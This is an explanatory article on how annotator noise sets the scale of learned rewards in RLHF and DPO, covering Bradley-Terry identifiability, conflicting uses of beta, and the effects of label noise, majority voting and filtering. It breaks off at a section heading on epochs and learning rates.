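# Reward scale, annotator noise and the KL coefficient in preference training

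## What are learned rewards, annotator noise and the KL coefficient?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It suits qualities such as tone or the right amount of detail, which most readers recognise but which are hard to write down as rules. ChatGPT made the method widely known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that RLHF is now one part of post-training, the longer process that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

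In RLHF, the KL coefficient controls how strongly training keeps a model near its starting point. Training balances this restraint against a learned reward, a score that stands in for human approval. The scale of that score depends on how consistently the annotators judged, and ordinary preference data aren't enough to determine how consistent they were. A coefficient of 0.1 can therefore restrain the model strongly on one dataset and weakly on another.

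### One comparison, from annotator to trained model

Suppose a language model writes two responses to a prompt asking why the sky is blue. Both are correct, but response A is short and response B rambles. An annotator picks A. The dataset entry for this comparison contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not how strongly the annotator preferred A.

Developers collect many such picks and fit a reward model to them. By Lambert's count, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts in this step for InstructGPT, the model whose training method ChatGPT followed. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number.

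A simple table of scores would not work for reward modelling, because a given response normally appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to determine its score, so the network has to generalise from similar texts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with chatbot leaderboards, where more than 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models.

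For each pair, the fitting procedure takes the difference between the two scores and converts it into a predicted probability that the annotator picks A. It then adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where r is the learned reward and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these figures, so only differences in reward carry meaning.

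The last step trains the language model. The model writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model only approximates the annotators' judgements, so too much optimisation against it tends to produce bad text that still scores highly. Lambert mentions repeated text and sudden switches of language. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model from which training starts. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is anything that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the actions are whole responses.

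### The random error in each judgement

The fitting step assumes that an annotator's pick has a probability. The usual justification comes from random utility models, a standard tool for studying choices among a few options. Each response has a utility u, its value to the annotators. Each judgement adds a random error ε to that utility, perhaps from skimming, fatigue or an uncharitable reading of one sentence, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) presents the model in this form.

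Response A wins when u_A + ε_A is greater than u_B + ε_B, which is the same as saying that ε_B − ε_A is smaller than u_A − u_B. How often this happens depends on the distribution of the errors. Suppose they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, whose spread is set by a noise scale s. The difference between two such errors then follows the logistic distribution with the same scale, and the probability works out as

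P(A preferred to B) = σ((u_A − u_B)/s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. When s = 1, a utility gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that A wins, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but adds less and less to the probability as it approaches 100%.

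If the utility gap stays at 2, careful annotators with s = 0.5 pick A 98% of the time, while careless ones with s = 2 pick it 73% of the time. As s grows, the probability approaches 50%. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same observation in a version of the model where the noise scale varies by prompt.

Assuming Gaussian rather than Gumbel errors changes the model little. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone makes that assumption, and it produces a similar S-shaped curve and also divides the utility gap by the spread of the errors. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic version's popularity to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics.

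They also interpret the error differently. In their account, each annotator judges deterministically but with personal biases, and the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. Under this interpretation, s measures disagreement between people and has little to do with carelessness. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that treating conflicting picks as noisy observations of one shared truth overlooks that the conflict may reflect real differences in values. The source of s affects what a utility means when annotators disagree, but not the arithmetic, because s enters the formula in the same place regardless.

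The loss given earlier omits s because practitioners set it to 1 by convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this unit scale among the assumptions behind the usual formula. The convention is harmless for predicting picks because, as Sun and colleagues remark, the utilities can absorb s. But this changes the units of the learned reward, which with ideal data equals u/s plus an arbitrary constant. A utility gap of 2 with s = 2 produces the same reward gap, 1, as a utility gap of 1 with s = 1. No number of comparisons of this kind would distinguish the two cases.

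### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

The full RLHF objective sets the learned reward against the penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, π is the model in training, y is its response, π_ref is the reference policy, and E is an average over prompts and responses. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this kind of penalty.

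KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it for one prompt, take each response, find the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose only two responses, A and B, are possible, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. If training raises the probability of A to 80%, the divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats. Suppose also that the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. The table compares four policies that training might reach, at two values of β.

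| Probability of A | KL (nats) | Expected reward | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (reference) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

At β = 1, the 80% policy is the best of the four, and the 99% policy does worse than no training. At β = 0.1, the 99% policy is best. The responses and their rewards are the same in both columns, and only the KL penalty differs. β sets the size of that penalty, in units of learned reward per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy.

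The divergence also depends on the starting probability. If the reference policy had given A only 1%, raising it to 50% would produce a divergence of 1.61 nats, more than eight times that of going from 50% to 80%. This direction of the divergence heavily penalizes responses that the reference policy would almost never write, which is roughly what developers want from a safeguard against strange text.

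Models can write too many responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence by sampling. The current model generates a response, both models assign it a log-probability, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is the estimate. The divergence measured at the end of a run is the achieved KL. It is an outcome of training, unlike β, which is set beforehand.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training widens the log-ratio margin Δ. To compute Δ, take the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the trained model, then subtract the same difference under the reference model. The loss on one pair is −log σ(βΔ), where β comes from the RLHF objective above through DPO's derivation.

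### Notation, and the several meanings of "beta"

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u | utility | how good a response is to the annotators, in units that do not depend on how noisily they judge |
| s | noise scale | the size of the random error in a judgement |
| r | learned reward | the reward model's score; with ideal data, u/s plus a constant |
| β | nominal coefficient | the number a practitioner sets: the KL multiplier in RLHF, or beta in DPO |
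| λ | effective coefficient | the same penalty in units of utility, λ = β·s |

The last row follows from the units. One unit of learned reward equals s units of utility, so a KL penalty of β rewards per nat equals β·s utilities per nat. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separates the two quantities in the same way, writing DPO's β as λ/s.

The letter β has no settled meaning. In Lambert's book it multiplies the KL penalty, so raising it keeps the model closer to the reference. Halpern and colleagues write the multiplier as 1/β, so raising β lets the model move further away. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) use β to describe the annotators. It multiplies the reward gap inside the logistic function, so a larger value means more deterministic choices. This quantity is often called rationality, and it is the inverse of the noise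 scale. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses β for the noise scale itself, so a larger value means noisier choices.

Papers also use τ for different quantities. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, use τ for the KL multiplier and β for a mixing weight unrelated to the KL penalty or annotator noise, while *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses τ for the annotators' noise. Anyone applying one paper's recommended value to another paper's method has to check the formulas first.

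Some of these differences are in interpretation as well as notation. Imai and colleagues use the standard DPO loss, with β in its usual place and at the common default of 0.1. They interpret β as the strength of the preference signal, while Lambert interprets it as the weight on staying close to the reference model. If β equals λ/s, as in Kruzhilov's account, both interpretations have some merit, because β changes when either λ or s does.

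Suppose two teams both set β to 0.1, but the first team's annotators judge with a noise scale s of 1 and the second team's with an s of 3. In units of utility, the KL penalty is 0.1 per nat for the first team and 0.3 per nat for the second. Their configuration files are identical, and because neither team knows its own s, neither knows how strong a penalty it has chosen in those units.

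## Why can comparisons not separate reward scale from annotator noise?

Neither team could find its noise scale by studying its comparisons more closely. The reason takes two lines of algebra. In the Bradley-Terry formula, multiply every utility and the noise scale by the same positive number c, and

σ((c·u_A − c·u_B)/(c·s)) = σ((u_A − u_B)/s).

The c cancels for every pair, so every choice probability stays the same. A preference dataset is a set of draws from these probabilities, so any dataset is exactly as likely after the change as before it.

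Suppose annotators pick A over B 73% of the time. This could result from a utility gap of 1 with noise scale s = 1, or from a gap of 5 with s = 5. In the second case, the annotators' preference is five times as strong, but their errors are also five times as large. Adding comparisons with a third response, C, doesn't distinguish the two cases.

| | Mild preferences, careful judging | Strong preferences, careless judging |
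| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise scale s | 1 | 5 |
| Utilities of A, B and C | 3, 2, 0 | 15, 10, 0 |
| Annotators pick A over B | 73% | 73% |
| Annotators pick B over C | 88% | 88% |
| Annotators pick A over C | 95% | 95% |

Utility has no natural unit, but the two columns describe different situations once utility has a unit from outside the comparisons. If one unit is the benefit of saving a reader one minute, then showing the reader B instead of A wastes one minute in the first column and five in the second. In *Derivation of the logit model*, a course note on the same mathematics, Bierlaire warns that a scale parameter can exist even though the data do not identify it, and that this matters most when someone applies the model.

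### More labels, and repeated labels

Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. In *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, Canen and Ramsay (2023) formally define a model as identified if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of observable data. This definition assumes an infinite sample, so sample size doesn't matter. One of their examples is the logit model, social scientists' name for the model used here. Its coefficients are not identified if the spread of its errors is unknown.

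More labels make the estimate of (u_A − u_B)/s more precise, but they don't identify s. This ratio equals the log-odds that annotators pick A, which is the logarithm of the probability that they do divided by the probability that they don't. With 100 labels of the 73% pair, a researcher can estimate the log-odds as 1.0 with a standard error of about 0.23. With a million labels, the standard error falls to about 0.002, but s could still be any positive number.

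Labelling the same pair many times does not separate reward scale from annotator noise, because each label records only which response the annotator preferred. If you weigh a stone ten times on a kitchen scale, the spread of the readings shows the scale's error in grams. A comparison is more like a balance with two pans, where you see only which pan goes down. If the heavier stone's pan goes down 73 times in 100, the stones might differ by one gram on a fairly good balance or by five grams on a bad one.

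Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, reaches the same conclusion through Fisher information, which measures how much a label reveals about small changes in the unknowns. Write g for the utility gap, a for the annotators' rationality (1/s) and p for the probability that they pick A. The information that one label carries about g and a together is p(1 − p) times the matrix

| | g | a |
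| --- | --- | --- |
| **g** | a² | a·g |
| **a** | a·g | g² |

The determinant of this matrix is a²g² − (a·g)², which is zero. So a small percentage increase in g or a has no detectable effect on the labels if the other decreases by the same percentage. A thousand labels of the same pair multiply the matrix by a thousand, but the determinant is still zero.

Repeated labels help determine which response is better. Xing derives a minimum number of labels for determining the direction of a known gap with a given reliability. For a gap of 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, the formula gives at least 4 labels when s = 1 and at least 82 when s = 5. But no number of labels can separate the size of the gap from s. That requires a different kind of information, such as response times or annotators' reports of how strongly they prefer A.

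### What comparisons do determine

Unlimited comparisons determine the log-odds of every pair, and therefore every utility gap in units of s. The sign of the log-odds gives the ranking, because s is positive. Comparisons also give the ratio of two gaps if annotators judge both with the same noise, because s cancels. For example, B's lead over C is twice A's lead over B in both columns of the table above.

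Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a general test: a quantity can be identified only if it takes the same value in all settings of the unknowns that would produce the same distribution of data. For models of choice between two options, Gao finds that choice probabilities and ratios of coefficients pass the test, while levels of utility and average changes in utility fail it.

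Percentage changes in utility fail too, because they also depend on where zero is. Gao gives the example of a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, which is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. A claim that training raised a model's average reward by 50%, say from 2 to 3, has the same problem. Adding 100 to every score would not change any of the reward model's predictions, but the same increase would then be about 1%.

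The effective coefficient λ also fails Gao's test, because for the same β it is five times as large in the second column of the table as in the first.

### Setting the noise scale to 1

Once s is set to 1, the scale of the learned reward is well determined, so it is fair to ask what problem remains.

Gao distinguishes "identified" from "identified under normalization". A normalization picks one representative from each group of indistinguishable cases. Gao proves that this does not let us learn more about the original quantity from the data. Instead, it lets us determine a different quantity, which in preference training is u/s. This ratio measures how consistently annotators choose, and it tracks the strength of their preferences only while s is constant.

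Suppose the same annotators judge the 73% pair again at the end of a long shift, when their noise scale has doubled from 1 to 2. The difference between the two responses matters as much to them as before, but they notice it less reliably. They now pick A 62% of the time, and the learned reward gap falls from 1 to 0.5. Anyone who reads reward as strength of preference would wrongly conclude that the difference matters half as much to them.

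I have no objection to using annotator noise as the unit of reward within one dataset with uniform noise, if only rankings and relative gaps matter, because these don't depend on the unit.

Measuring reward in units of annotator noise works for comparing responses within one dataset, but the size of that unit can differ between datasets. A KL coefficient that one team tuned on its own data may therefore not transfer to another team's dataset.

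### The shape of the errors can be tested, but not their size

The Bradley-Terry model assumes both a shape and a scale for the errors. Gao treats the choice of shape, such as logistic or Gaussian, as a claim about the world, and only the scale within the chosen family as a convention.

The shape of the error distribution can be tested because it determines how preferences combine. If annotators pick A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 88.1% of the time, the log-odds are 1 and 2. With logistic errors, log-odds add along a chain, so the log-odds for A over C are 3 and annotators should pick A 95.3% of the time. With Gaussian errors, the same two percentages imply 96.4%. A researcher with thousands of labels per pair could find out which prediction is closer. Multiplying both the utilities and the errors by five would not change either prediction.

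Xing uses this additivity to test the model. The log-odds around a loop of comparisons from A to B to C and back to A should sum to 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. Reward scores can reproduce all the log-odds only if every such loop sums to zero.

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time.

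This is evidence against an exact Bradley-Terry model of the pooled votes, but the misfit is small, roughly 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for sampling noise. Limited attention could cause it, but so could pooling votes across different prompts and annotators, as Xing acknowledges. Either way, the result is not evidence about the overall size of the errors.

Asking annotators to choose among more than two responses reveals more about their errors, but again not the size of those errors. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies Gaussian errors that may be correlated across responses. Suppose annotators like responses A, B and C equally, but A and B are near-copies, so whatever misleads a reader about A also misleads them about B. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would with independent errors. But if annotators pick the best of all three,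 C wins about half the time instead of a third.

The paper proves that pairwise choices cannot identify such correlations in general, but best-of-three choices can. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues still have to fix the overall scale by convention, because multiplying all the utilities and their errors by the same positive number does not change the probability of any ranking.

### The same problem in econometrics

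Economists face the same ambiguity in the logit models they have long used to study choices such as whether to travel by bus or by car. They estimate a coefficient for each attribute of an option, such as its cost or duration. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, restates the standard position that a logit model identifies utility only up to scale, and that analysts usually fix the scale of the errors and estimate all the coefficients. They could equally well fix one coefficient and estimate the scale.

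The convention affects the coefficients that software reports. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for a statistics package, explains that logit models fix the variance of each error at π²/6, or about 1.6. The same choices therefore produce coefficients about 1.3 times as large as they would if the variance were fixed at 1.

The ambiguity matters most when an analyst compares two datasets. Suppose a travel survey in one city gives coefficients of −0.10 per minute of travel and −0.50 per pound of cost, and one in another city gives −0.05 and −0.25. People in the second city may care half as much about both time and money, or they may care just as much but have chosen more erratically because the questionnaire was confusing. The data fit both explanations, so the analyst can't conclude from −0.10 and −0.05 that travel time matters less to people in the second city.

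The ratio of the coefficients is safe to compare between the two cities. In the first, dividing 0.10 by 0.50 gives £0.20 per minute, or £12 per hour, and the result is the same in the second. If only the time coefficient had halved, the value of time would have fallen to £6 per hour, which would be evidence of a real difference in tastes.

Economists can avoid this problem because prices give them a common unit. Gao shows that in the standard logit model the money value of a change in policy does not depend on the error scale, because the scale cancels against the price coefficient. An ordinary comparison of two chatbot answers has no price attached. A developer who finds a reward gap of 2 on one dataset and 1 on another therefore cannot tell whether the difference comes from reward scale or annotator noise, just as the analyst cannot when comparing −0.10 with −0.05.

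### Annotators with different reliability

The discussion so far has assumed one noise scale for every judgement. Real annotators differ in reliability, and those differences provide some information. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a reliability that multiplies the reward gap inside the logistic function. It ranges from 1 for an ideal annotator to −1 for someone who deliberately picks the worse response, with 0 for someone who clicks at random.

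Suppose one annotator picks A over B 88% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time. Their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first annotator is twice as reliable as the second. But noise scales of 1 and 2 with a reward gap of 2 fit these figures, and so do noise scales of 5 and 10 with a gap of 10. The comparisons determine only the ratio of the reward gap to each annotator's noise scale. We can therefore estimate how reliable annotators are relative to each other, which is enough to discount those who click at random, but we can't estimate their absolute reliability.

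Capping reliability at 1 doesn't determine the scale, because you can double every reward and halve every reliability without exceeding the cap. Shejole and colleagues set the scale by convention. After each round of fitting, their algorithm centres the rewards on zero, rescales them to a root-mean-square of 1 and adjusts the reliabilities to compensate.

Allowing negative reliability creates a further ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore can't distinguish honest annotators from annotators with the opposite preferences who deliberately choose the option they like less. Telling them apart requires assuming that most annotators are trying to do the job.

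Estimating relative reliability also requires the annotators to label some of the same responses. If one annotator labels only cooking questions and another only tax questions, a difference in consistency could come from the people or from the questions. The model also assigns all annotators the same utilities, so someone who values brevity where the others value detail will look unreliable, however carefully they read.

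### Noise that varies by prompt

Some questions are harder to judge than others, so annotator noise can vary between prompts. If noise is uniform among the responses to a single prompt, Xing's analysis implies that it only rescales the rewards for that prompt, preserving their ranking and the ratios of the gaps between them. But annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so no comparison links the scale of one prompt to that of another, and each prompt has its own unknown scale factor.

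Suppose the better answer to the question about the blue sky leads by 2 units of utility, and annotators judge it with noise s = 1. The better answer to a question about inheritance tax leads by 4 units, but annotators find tax law difficult and judge it with s = 4. They pick the better answer 88% of the time for the sky question and 73% of the time for the tax question. The learned reward gaps are therefore 2 for the sky question and 1 for the tax question, although the real gap is twice as large for the tax question.

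The loop test would not detect this, because every loop stays within one prompt and sums to zero. A reward model uses one network to score all prompts, so it might happen to put them on similar scales, but that would come from the network's design and training, not from the comparisons. In units of utility, the KL penalty in a single training run is four times as strong on the tax question as on the sky question.

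### Noise that varies by pair

Difficulty can also vary between pairs of responses to the same prompt. Xing models annotators as people with limited attention, who notice some differences more easily than others. A split near 50–50 may then mean that the comparison is "hard because close", with two responses of similar value, or "hard because hidden", with a large difference that takes effort to find. Comparing a correct answer with a fluent one that contains a subtle but serious mistake is hard in the second way, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers almost the same reward.

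Varying noise can even reverse the fitted ranking. The following case uses Xing's example at one noise level, with utilities of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Utility gap | Noise scale | Log-odds | Annotators pick the better response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 88% |

This could happen if B and C share a layout, which makes C's missing step easy to see beside B, while A takes a different approach that readers find hard to compare with either. The majority is right about every pair, but when each pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 128 in total and A wins 120, because B beats C so often. The fit therefore puts B first, with a reward of about 1.11, compared with 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

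The log-odds around this loop sum to 2.0, so the test would detect the problem, but only if annotators compare all three pairs. In most preference data, each response appears in only one comparison.

Majority votes would have given the right order here. Xing's Proposition 3 shows that if noise varies freely by pair but nothing else distorts the judgements, any set of rewards that agrees with the majority on every compared pair fits the data. The comparisons therefore show the direction of each preference but nothing about its size. For example, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit the table above, and so do utilities of 100, 1 and 0.

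If each pair can have its own bias, for instance towards the longer or more confident answer, comparisons also cannot show which answer is better. The log-odds are then the utility gap divided by s, plus the bias. In the earlier pair, annotators pick A 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1. With s = 1, A could be better by 1 with no bias, or B could be better by 3 with a bias of 4 towards A, since −3 + 4 = 1. Xing proves that for any rewards, some set of biases makes them fit the data perfectly, so more comparisons or a larger reward model would not rule any of them out.

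Real biases are probably more regular than a separate, unrestricted bias for every pair, but a regular bias can still be undetectable from comparisons. Xing points out that a consistent taste for familiar formats or concise answers behaves exactly like a component of reward, and it passes the loop test. Developers can cancel a bias towards whichever response appears first by randomising the order, but a taste for a familiar format depends on the response itself, so it stays in the learned reward whatever the order.

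## What determines how large learned rewards come out in practice?

The formula r = u/s describes a fit to unlimited comparisons from annotators who all judge with the same noise. Real preference datasets mix careful and careless annotators, contain outright mistakes, and usually have only one label per pair. These differences change the size of the fitted rewards, and so does how developers clean the labels and train the reward model.

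### Careful and careless annotators in one dataset

Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model follows if every annotator's errors have the same scale. Suppose instead that half the labels come from a careful annotator with s = 0.5 and half from a careless one with s = 2. Both have the same utilities and judge the same pairs, but the dataset does not record who gave which label, so the reward model can only fit the average of their choice probabilities. For a utility gap of 2, they choose the higher-utility response 98% and 73% of the time, which averages to 85.7%, or log-odds of 1.79.

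| Utility gap | Reward gap, careful annotator alone | Reward gap, careless annotator alone | Reward gap, both pooled | Pooled reward per unit of utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The pooled reward gaps lie between the two annotators' own, but a utility gap four times as large gives a reward gap only 2.5 times as large. This is because the careful annotator almost never errs on an obvious pair, so nearly all the mistakes in the data come from the careless one, and the log-odds depend heavily on how rare mistakes are. As the utility gap grows, each extra unit of utility adds less to the reward gap, and the increase falls towards 0.5, the rate for the careless annotator alone.

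A small share of careless labels is enough to do this. If one label in ten comes from the careless annotator, the reward gap falls from 2 to 1.77 for the one-unit pair and from 8 to 4.39 for the four-unit pair.

So no single value of s describes the pooled data. If annotators compare three responses with utilities of 4, 2 and 0, the pooled log-odds are 1.79 for each neighbouring pair and 2.76 for the outer pair. No set of scores can match all three, because scores that matched the neighbouring pairs would put the outer pair at 3.57. With equal numbers of labels per pair, a Bradley-Terry fit gives compromise reward gaps of 1.62 for each neighbouring pair and 3.24 for the outer pair.

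### Labels reversed at random

Some mistakes have nothing to do with how close the two responses are. An annotator clicks the wrong button, or a bug swaps two columns. Suppose such faults reverse a fraction ε of all labels. If annotators mean to pick the better response with probability p, the dataset shows them doing so with probability

(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p).

The probability that the better response is recorded as preferred can never exceed 1 − ε. With ε = 10%, even a perfect response beats a terrible one in only 90% of the records, so the log-odds can't rise above 2.2. The table compares the effect of this limit with that of a modest increase in the noise scale, from 1 to 1.25.

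| Utility gap | Reward gap, s = 1 | Reward gap, s = 1.25 | Reward gap, s = 1 and 10% of labels reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 6.40 | 2.19 |

Both kinds of error shrink rewards by about a fifth when utility gaps are small, but they affect large gaps differently. More noise divides every gap by the same number, whereas reversals flatten the top of the scale until a utility gap of 8 produces hardly more reward than a gap of 4. People who click at random have the same effect as reversals. They are right half the time, so a dataset with 20% of its labels from them looks just like one with 10% of its labels reversed.

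Reversals, unlike a uniform change in s, can be detected in the labels. A researcher can collect many labels on pairs where one response is plainly useless. If annotators still pick the useless response 10% of the time, and that rate doesn't fall as the difference in quality grows, the errors are probably accidental reversals.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) directly varied the noise scale, also called the temperature. Their method uses preferences to learn a correction to a human-written reward function, and they simulated the annotators with the Bradley-Terry formula. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds, so annotators who label a given pair correctly 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 do so 75% of the time at 2. Reversing 19% of labels at random would cause the same drop on that pair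 but a larger one on easier pairs. If annotators label a pair correctly 99% of the time, their accuracy would fall to 91% with the doubled temperature and to 81% with the reversals.

The percentages are calculated, but the experiment measured how well an agent performed in a small gridworld after training on the repaired reward. Raising the temperature to 1.1 made no difference, which is unsurprising because the 90% pair only falls to 88%. Doubling the original temperature made the agent perform worse. That could be because the reward gaps implied by the labels had halved, or because each label carried less information about which behaviour was better. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

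### Majority votes, filters and soft labels

When several annotators vote on a pair and disagree, standard practice is to replace their votes with a single majority label, according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). This makes the annotators look more consistent than they are. Suppose each annotator independently picks A with probability 73%, so the log-odds are 1. The majority of three picks A 82% of the time, with log-odds of 1.53, and the majority of five picks A 88% of the time, with log-odds of 1.95. A reward model trained on the majority-of-five labels therefore learns a reward gap nearly twice as large as it would from the individual votes.

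Discarding pairs with split votes inflates rewards further. If three annotators each independently pick A with probability p, they all pick A with probability p³ and all pick B with probability (1 − p)³. The odds of A among the remaining labels are therefore the cube of the original odds, which triples the log-odds, so a reward gap of 1 becomes 3.

Filters like this are common even where each pair gets one judgement. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) mentions that HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset of human comparisons, leaves out pairs that annotators found indistinguishable. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, drop pairs with identical ratings. For example, suppose a pair has a utility gap of 1, with s = 1, and annotators call it a tie whenever they perceive a difference smaller than 1. After the developers remove the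 ties, A wins 81% of the remaining labels instead of 73%, and the reward gap rises from 1 to 1.43.

This happens because the filter and the labels come from the same noisy judgements. If the developers used independent evidence to find the close pairs, such as automated tests of two computer programs, removing those pairs would raise the average reward gap in the dataset but would not change the log-odds of any remaining pair.

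Soft labels record the proportion of annotators who prefer each response. If two out of three prefer A, the training target is 0.67, and the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.69. As Fang and colleagues put it, the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin between the two rewards. Soft labels produce a much smaller gap than majority labels, but mostly by removing the inflation that majority voting introduced. Over many similar pairs, the average soft label equals the probability that one annotator picks A, so the fit recovers the same gap as it would from the individual votes.

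A pair of responses that splits annotators into two groups with strong opposing preferences gets the same small reward gap as a pair that nobody cares about, so the reward gap doesn't distinguish disagreement from indifference.

### One label per pair

When a pair of responses has only one label, the logistic loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as the reward gap in favor of the preferred response grows, to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. A model flexible enough to set each pair's gap separately can always reduce the loss by widening the gap, because the best fit to one label for A and none for B is a probability of 1 that A is preferred, which requires an infinite gap in the Bradley-Terry model.

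Azar and colleagues pointed this out in their 2023 paper introducing identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analysed the case where no response appears twice in the dataset and the model has a free parameter for every response. They proved that minimising the DPO loss then sends the log-ratio margin of every pair to infinity for any positive beta. Beta can slow this growth but can't stop it. The setting is artificial, but Fisch and colleagues argue that practice is closer to it than it appears, since datasets often have one label per pair and models have billions of parameters. Their proof is about DPO, but the loss for a reward model has the same form.

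A learned reward gap can be far too large when a pair has few labels, as an example in *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The thousand labels give a fitted gap of about 1 between the first and second responses, give or take 0.07. The single label makes the fitted gap between the first and third infinite, with a 27% chance that it has the wrong sign. Zhu and colleagues note that the fit would converge to the true rewards if the number of labels kept growing while each pair's share stayed fixed.

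Since the data do not supply a finite answer for single-label pairs, the training procedure does. Consider one such pair, and suppose training widens its gap by many small steps of gradient descent, starting from zero. Measure training time so that the gap initially grows by half a unit per unit of time. Its later growth follows from the slope of the loss:

| Training time | Reward gap | Predicted chance that annotators pick the preferred response |
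| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

Growth slows but never stops, and each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3. A higher learning rate has the same effect as a longer run. None of these figures depends on s, because the pair has the same single label however careful the annotator was.

Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, keeps the gap finite. In a simplified version that adds w/2 times the squared gap to the loss, the gap settles at 1.6 for w = 0.1, 3.4 for w = 0.01 and 5.2 for w = 0.001. Other penalties work similarly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) keeps the gap finite by adding a KL term to the reward model's own loss, unrelated to the one that restrains the language model. Label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a small chance α of being wrong, stops widening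 the gap once the predicted probability reaches 1 − α. At α = 0.1, the value Xie and colleagues used, this limits the gap to 2.2, as would reversing 10% of the labels.

### Epochs, learning rates and the network itself

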